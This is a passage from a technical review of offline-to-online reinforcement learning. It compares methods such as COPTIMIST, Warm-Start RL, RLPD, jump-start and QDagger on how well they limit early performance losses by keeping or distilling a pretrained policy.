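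StepMix also requires that every episode start fresh, which a broken robot can't do, and that the environment stay the same. Suppose a worn joint lowers the baseline policy's survival rate from 0.98 to 0.96 per step. Its return drops to 0.665, so falling back to it no longer keeps the return above the floor of 0.70. The algorithm might take a long time to detect this, because its table still contains all the data from before the change.

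Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, replace the table with a more general model. They describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of them, so the computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. Their agent must keep a separate measure, such as remaining battery charge, above a threshold in every episode. If that measure is the reward itself, the requirement is the same as Li and colleagues' condition.

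Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm weighs an optimistic estimate of the reward against a pessimistic estimate of safety. Before each episode, it searches for the smallest weight on safety that keeps the pessimistic estimate above the threshold. If even the largest weight isn't enough, it runs a known safe policy for the whole episode. They prove that, with high probability, the agent never violates the safety constraint, and that the number of episodes run with the safe policy grows only logarithmically.

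The safe policy must exceed the threshold by a known margin ξ, and the regret bound contains a factor of 1/ξ. It is an open question whether an algorithm for such general constraints can avoid this factor. StepMix avoids it, but only in the tabular setting and with a constraint on the reward itself. A more serious obstacle for robots is that the features must be known in advance, whereas a neural network learns its features during training. A designer could take them from the frozen offline network, but the environment might not be linear in them.

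SOOPER, the fallback method by Wendl and colleagues, covers continuous states without assuming a linear environment. It limits costs and also bounds the total reward lost during learning relative to the best safe policy. The proof requires smooth dynamics with known constants and accurate uncertainty estimates. The experiments use neural networks, and researchers can test and adjust a network's estimates but not prove them correct. SOOPER limits a cost rather than the shortfall from a baseline, although a designer could define the cost as missed reward, as Li and colleagues did for DOPE.

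Research also continues on much simpler problems, where each decision is a single step. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns a representation across several conservative bandit tasks.

### Judging policies by old episodes

Another approach estimates a policy's return without a model of the environment, using episodes that other policies produced. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to the condition on totals. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, reweights old episodes by how likely the candidate policy is to produce them, much as Thomas and colleagues' test does.

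COPTIMIST compares the candidate with the whole mixture of policies that have run so far, which keeps the weights smaller. For example, if a policy has run in a tenth of all episodes, no episode can get a weight above 10 when the agent estimates that policy's return. The algorithm also caps the weights, which adds some bias but reduces variation. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate and runs it only if the sum of the cautious estimates for this and all earlier policies meets the condition. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

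Daoudi and colleagues prove that COPTIMIST meets the condition with high probability and that the number of episodes in which it uses the baseline grows only logarithmically. The result allows continuous states, but it requires that all the policies under consideration overlap enough for old episodes to be informative about new policies, and that the baseline is not already optimal.

On a small grid, COPTIMIST never broke the condition, but an episodic relative of CUCRL2 had lower regret. The other test was a continuous version of the task in which an underpowered car climbs a hill, with a tolerated loss of 50 per cent. The researchers capped the margins of error at 20 because the theoretical ones made the agent too cautious, but this removed the theoretical basis for the method's safety. COPTIMIST still met the condition and performed almost as well as its unconstrained version. With other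 caps it also found the best policy, but took more than 5,000 iterations.

COPTIMIST doesn't scale to large neural networks, because searching over all policies is too hard and the weights vary too much in long tasks. Daoudi and colleagues therefore also propose a looser scheme with three interchangeable parts:

- any standard learning algorithm, which proposes the next policy;
- fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate critic for that policy on the stored data;
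- a measure of uncertainty, from several critics trained on different samples of the data.

Before each episode, the agent adds up cautious value estimates for all the policies so far and runs the baseline if the total is too low. Each estimate comes from a critic that evaluates one fixed policy, unlike the critic in policy expansion. The check applies to the whole episode, so the agent doesn't switch policies step by step.

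On a task where a cart balances a pole, the agent stayed close to the baseline at first and later reached the maximum score. The same learner without the check did much worse than the baseline early on. On a hopping robot and a running "cheetah", the agent met the condition most of the time. The researchers had to make the test stricter than the condition for the agent to meet it fully, because the critics overestimated returns. For example, an agent that must earn 80 per cent of the baseline's return might have to pass a test at 90 per cent. A designer can find the right correction only by trial and error, and each error may be expensive on a real robot. The results also come from only three runs per task.

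One lower bound does hold for any neural network. If returns can't be negative, no policy earns less than zero. Suppose the ten-step robot runs the retained policy for 500 episodes and succeeds in 81.7 per cent of them. With 95 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, the retained policy's true return is at least 0.762. With a floor of 0.70, the robot can then give a random 8 per cent of its episodes entirely to the new policy, however bad that policy is, because

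0.92 × 0.762 ≈ 0.70.

This is EpsMix with the new policy's lower bound set to zero. It needs no model, table or critic, but it still needs fresh starts and an unchanged environment. Increasing the share beyond 8 per cent would require a reliable lower bound for the new policy, which keeps changing as it trains. The designer could periodically freeze a copy of the policy and count its successes, but each check would require more test episodes.

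## What experiments show about early losses and the price of keeping the old policy

In an environment with five states, researchers can compare the expected return of every training episode with a minimum acceptable level. Experiments with neural networks rarely do this. Most compare the agents' final performance, but an agent with an excellent final score may have lost a lot of return earlier in training.

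### What a learning curve measures

The **training return** is what the agent earns in the episodes it learns from, including the effects of exploratory actions and of whichever policy the handover rule puts in control. The **evaluation return** comes from separate test episodes, in which researchers pause learning and usually switch off exploration. The early shortfall depends on training returns because the agent breaks parcels or chills patients during training episodes.

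Training and test returns can differ greatly. If the ten-step robot uses policy expansion with an exact critic, an inverse temperature of 10 and an untrained new policy, it earns 0.615 per training episode. In test episodes that always use the higher-rated action, it earns 0.817, the same as the retained policy, so the test curve shows no loss. With jump-start, the test return can instead be too low. When the guide takes nine steps, the training return is 0.750, but a test of the new policy alone gives 0.349.

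Infrequent tests and averaged results can also hide early losses. The main jump-start scores come only from the end of training, and Uchendu and colleagues tested the new policy once every 1,000 to 10,000 steps during training. Zhang and colleagues present return curves averaged over tasks, where a gain in one task can hide a loss in another. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam and colleagues tested their agents every 100,000 steps. At that interval, the ten-step robot could run an untrained policy for 60,000 steps, lose about 2,800 successes and recover before the next test, so the curve would not show the loss.

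Zhou and colleagues use the frozen policy to collect the first data, a method they call Warm-Start RL. They reran it on six tasks, testing it every 2,000 steps for the first 50,000. Performance dipped, as described at the start of this report, then recovered faster than with two older algorithms. The evidence for that recovery comes only from evaluation runs, as does the evidence in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that freezing prevents collapse. Some of the fallback studies are more informative about early losses, because Wagener and colleagues and Xue and colleagues counted safety violations and crashes during training itself.

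### Protecting the policy or the data

Warm-Start RL copies the pretrained policy and critic into the online agent and discards the recorded data. After 5,000 steps of data collection, it trains both with soft actor-critic, using ten critics and four updates per step. It drops the caution built into offline algorithms because that caution slows learning once the agent can gather its own data.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD, short for reinforcement learning with prior data, which does nearly the reverse. The policy and critic start with random weights, and half of every training batch comes from the recorded data. Layer normalization keeps the critic from assigning enormous values to unfamiliar actions. When the data consisted of only 22 expert demonstrations, agents without layer normalization made no progress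 on any of three robot-hand tasks.

RLPD has no old policy to protect its first episodes. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained agents may start better, but report that RLPD catches up after roughly 10,000 online steps. That delay matters little in a simulator, but on a real robot RLPD may not catch up at all. Zhou and colleagues tried a system based on RLPD on the peg-insertion task that Warm-Start RL mastered in 18 minutes. The system had the same recorded data but succeeded in none of 20 trials after 50 minutes. The robot often drifted into unfamiliar positions and stopped.

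Whether Warm-Start RL or RLPD works better depends on the task. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues report that Warm-Start RL does much better in a large ant maze, while RLPD does much better on a task where a robot hand moves a ball. They explain the difference by comparing the pretrained policy's return with the average return in the data. In the maze, the recorded episodes have an average return of 0.105, and a policy trained on them with Cal-QL, a cautious offline algorithm, gets 0.247. In the ball task, all 36 recorded episodes succeed, but a policy trained on them in the same way succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to preserve the policy in the maze and the data in the ball task.

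The experiments testing this idea covered 63 settings, combining 21 datasets with three ways of pretraining. Each setting was run with ten random seeds for 500,000 steps of online training. The comparison in every setting was between the better of two policy-preserving methods and the better of two data-preserving methods. The policy-preserving methods were a warm-up like that of Warm-Start RL and continued training that kept the offline algorithm's conservatism. The data-preserving methods replayed the recorded data, with or without resetting the networks to random weights.

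| Which source started out better | Settings | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Preserving the data won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained policy | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Roughly equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The recorded data | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings and predicted the opposite result in three. The other 15 were near misses, such as a predicted win that turned out to be a tie. These counts depend somewhat on the margin used for "roughly equal". The table uses 0.05, and with 0.1 the number of correct predictions falls to 37. Still, measuring two average returns is easy, and predictions based on the critic's values were right only about half the time and were the opposite of the result in 30 per cent of settings.

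These rankings use the last ten evaluations of each run, so they measure final performance. The appendix also gives the largest drop below the offline level and the largest gain above it. The next table shows both for the 32 settings where the pretrained policy was better than its data. A score of 1 is roughly expert performance or, in some tasks, success in every episode.

| Online training method | Largest drop in the first 50,000 steps | Largest gain within 500,000 steps |
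|---|---|---|
| Pretrained networks, new data only | 0.352 | 0.433 |
| With a warm-up | 0.328 | 0.471 |
| With offline caution | 0.162 | 0.319 |
| With recorded data | 0.293 | 0.421 |
| With recorded data and a reset | 0.615 | 0.396 |
| With offline caution and recorded data | 0.072 | 0.270 |

The method with the smallest early drop also had the smallest later gain. The warm-up had the largest gain but barely reduced the drop. For a hospital, the method in the bottom row would probably be a better choice than the warm-up, despite the warm-up's better result in the last column. The study used one update per step, while Warm-Start RL used four, so its results may not carry over exactly. The numbers are averages over very different tasks, and the drops vary widely from task to task. Taking the worst of several noisy evaluations also exaggerates each drop a little.

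The same measure is misleading when the data are better than the policy. With a warm-up, the average drop in those 23 settings is 0.671, but the published scores show that the pretrained policies were on average 0.53 below their data before online training began. Online learning therefore didn't cause most of the drop. A designer who wants to know the early shortfall should measure it from the retained policy's own return.

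The study supports a rule about what to preserve. It does not test jump-start or policy expansion, because none of its six methods keeps an old policy that can act throughout training.

### Why waiting longer does not remove the dip

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the length of the warm-up, having the frozen policy collect 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps of data before training began. The shortest warm-up sometimes made training unstable. The longest slowed improvement on one kitchen task, probably because so much of the stored data came from the old policy.

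In the other experiment, the policy stayed fixed while the critic trained online for 10,000 or 30,000 steps. Performance still dipped once the policy began to change, so the delay only postponed the problem. The policy had to adjust to a critic that had changed in the meantime, and its first changes led to states on which neither network had trained much.

They also argue that no method of this kind can avoid an initial loss in every environment. If a tiny change in an action can turn success into failure, the agent can't tell from the old data which changes are safe. This is a good argument against promising no loss at all, but it doesn't rule out keeping the loss small, since an agent can limit how often it uses the changed policy, as StepMix and EpsMix do.

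### A frozen model inside the agent

In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam and colleagues tested three algorithms on 35 tasks from seven domains of OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots that walk, play football and handle objects. Each agent trained for a million steps offline and a million online, with three random seeds per task, and lost access to the recorded data once online learning began. The researchers compared a behaviour model that kept learning to imitate the agent's latest actions with one that stayed frozen while the critic continued to learn. Freezing the model improved the average results of all three algorithms, although by different amounts.

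They explain the failure of continued imitation as a feedback loop:

1. The model imitates a small amount of recent experience and forgets much of the recorded behaviour.
2. It then proposes less varied actions, so the agent visits fewer kinds of states.
3. The critic trains on this narrow experience and becomes worse at telling good situations from bad ones.
4. The agent chooses worse actions, which the model imitates in turn.

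Several measurements fit this account. The model's error on held-out recorded actions rose sharply within the first 100,000 online steps. The variety of its actions fell, and so did the gap between the critic's ratings of the most and least successful episodes. Making the imitation term ten times weaker or stronger didn't help. Adding 25,000 steps from the pretrained policy to the online data prevented the worst collapses, though freezing still gave better final results. These tests show convincingly that continued imitation does harm, but they are weaker evidence for each link in the loop, because the measurements all got worse together.

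Freezing earlier also worked better on the task with two cubes. The final success rate was 0.85 with immediate freezing, 0.71 with freezing after 200,000 steps and 0.53 with freezing after 500,000. The model also had to represent several different good actions in the same state. When the researchers replaced it with a simple bell-shaped distribution around one action, performance collapsed even with freezing.

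In implicit flow Q-learning, one of the algorithms, a frozen model inside the actor generates 32 or 64 candidate actions at each step, and the agent takes the one that the critic rates highest. This differs from retaining a policy that can take over, because no rule returns control to the old behaviour if the critic is wrong.

Freezing the proposals does not guarantee a minimum return. Suppose 2 per cent of the frozen model's proposals would make the ten-step robot fall and the rest are safe. Taking one proposal at random gives a survival rate of 0.98 per step and an expected return of 0.817. With 32 proposals, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.98³², or 48 per cent. If the critic always ranks a bad one highest when there is one, the robot survives each step with probability 0.52, and its expected return over ten steps falls to about 0.002. Real critics rarely make errors this consistently.

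### Jump-start among other ways of reusing a policy

An early comparison by another team, *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), was unfavourable to jump-start. It gave a new agent access to an old one that had trained for 400 million frames on each of ten Atari games. The new agent had only 10 million frames and had to stop using the old one after 6 million. Scores were scaled so that a random player gets 0 and the old agent gets 1.

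An agent that learned from scratch reached about 0.39. Jump-start did no better, and it did worse when the old agent played for a long time at the start of each episode. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the new agent may never reach the states the old agent visits, and so may never learn to correct its own mistakes. Their version had no performance threshold. As in other tests without one, it chose the length of each start at random and shortened it on a schedule. Atari games also often reward the player long before the end, whereas Uchendu and colleagues designed jump-start for tasks where rewards are rare.

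The most successful method in the comparison was QDagger, which uses *distillation*. Distillation trains a new network to reproduce another network's action probabilities. QDagger first trains the new agent on a million recorded steps from the old one, and then continues with the new agent's own experience. In both phases it minimizes

critic error + λ × difference from the old policy's action probabilities,

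where λ shrinks to zero during online learning. The old agent never acts in the new agent's training episodes. It only indicates what it would have done in the states that the new agent reaches. QDagger scored higher than the old agent in 75 per cent of runs.

Jump-start did better in a later test by Zhou and colleagues. They strengthened it by starting the new policy as a copy of the old one and training with more updates per step, but they gave it no recorded data. It matched Warm-Start RL on robot hand tasks and did significantly worse on ant maze and kitchen tasks. They suspect that the difference came from the pretrained critic, which jump-start discards. Warm-Start RL also did worse in the mazes without that critic. Both comparisons measured how well the agents learned, not how many failures the guide prevented during training.

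### What the old policy costs

A weak old policy can limit how much the new one improves. When Agarwal and colleagues kept the distillation weight constant, the new agent surpassed the old one but soon stopped improving. It continued to improve when they gradually reduced the weight. Better old agents also produced better new ones, but two old agents with similar scores led to different results, so average return doesn't fully measure how useful a policy is as a teacher.

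In the three-regimes study, the pretrained policy was worse than its data in 23 settings. In 13 of these, agents that replayed the data did better if they also reset their networks. But an old policy with poor returns can be useful if it proposes varied actions. Islam and colleagues pretrained agents on deliberately poor data for two tasks, and the agents still improved online with a frozen behaviour model. The critic could find good actions among the many poor ones, which it couldn't do if the policy always made the same mistake.

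Freezing also assumes that the environment stays much the same. The three-regimes study uses the same environment offline and online, so its results don't show what happens when the environment changes. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model may have to adapt if conditions change greatly. Suppose a hospital replaces its windows and the old heating controller now overheats the wards. In policy expansion, the critic can learn from new experience that the old controller's actions have become worse. A fallback method that uses risk estimates from before the change may keep handing control to the old controller. Retraining the old policy would remove its main advantage, its known behaviour, so the designer would have to test it again before relying on it.

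The memory and computation required depend on the design. Policy expansion runs both policies at every step and needs a critic to rate each action. Jump-start runs only one policy at a time but has to store both until the guide is no longer needed. In implicit flow Q-learning, each proposal takes ten passes through the frozen model, so 32 to 64 proposals require 320 to 640 passes per action. A graphics processor can work on many proposals at once, but a small robot may not have one. Freezing a model saves the computation needed to train it, and deleting the recorded data once the agent no longer needs it saves storage.

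Distillation removes the old network from the finished agent and lets the new one have a different design. In another Atari experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used it to transfer a small network's skill to a larger, more modern one, which outperformed its teacher within 5 million frames. An identical network trained from scratch needed an extra 50 million frames, or about 48 hours on one graphics processor, to catch up with the distilled one.

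But distillation doesn't always preserve everything the old network learned. In a simulator for steering balloons through the stratosphere, one distilled agent matched the old controller and another surpassed it, but both scored lower than a copy of the old controller that had continued training. The old controller had originally trained over a wider region, and Agarwal and colleagues had no recordings from that training to give the new agents.

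If the finished agent keeps the old policy, it may depend on that policy indefinitely. This becomes a burden when a project replaces its agent many times, since each new agent could add another old policy. Removing the old policy can also be risky. The two complementary policies described earlier, each reliable in a different half of the task, succeed 81.7 per cent of the time together and 53.4 per cent alone. Removing the old one would reduce the return by about a third, even after training has finished.

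Removing an old policy can cause a second early drop in performance. In the Atari comparison, two methods that trained the new agent to imitate the old one lost performance when the imitation ended, even though both had reduced it gradually. One of them, kickstarting, differs from QDagger mainly in skipping the initial training on the old agent's data. The losses were smaller when the critic's targets included several real rewards before relying on its own estimate. The agents recovered quickly with three such rewards, but kickstarting's loss was severe with only one.

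The designer can also stop using the old policy but store its weights, then restore it if the new one fails. This takes little memory and no computation while the agent runs, but it helps only after someone notices the failure, which can take dozens of episodes even when the drop in performance is large.
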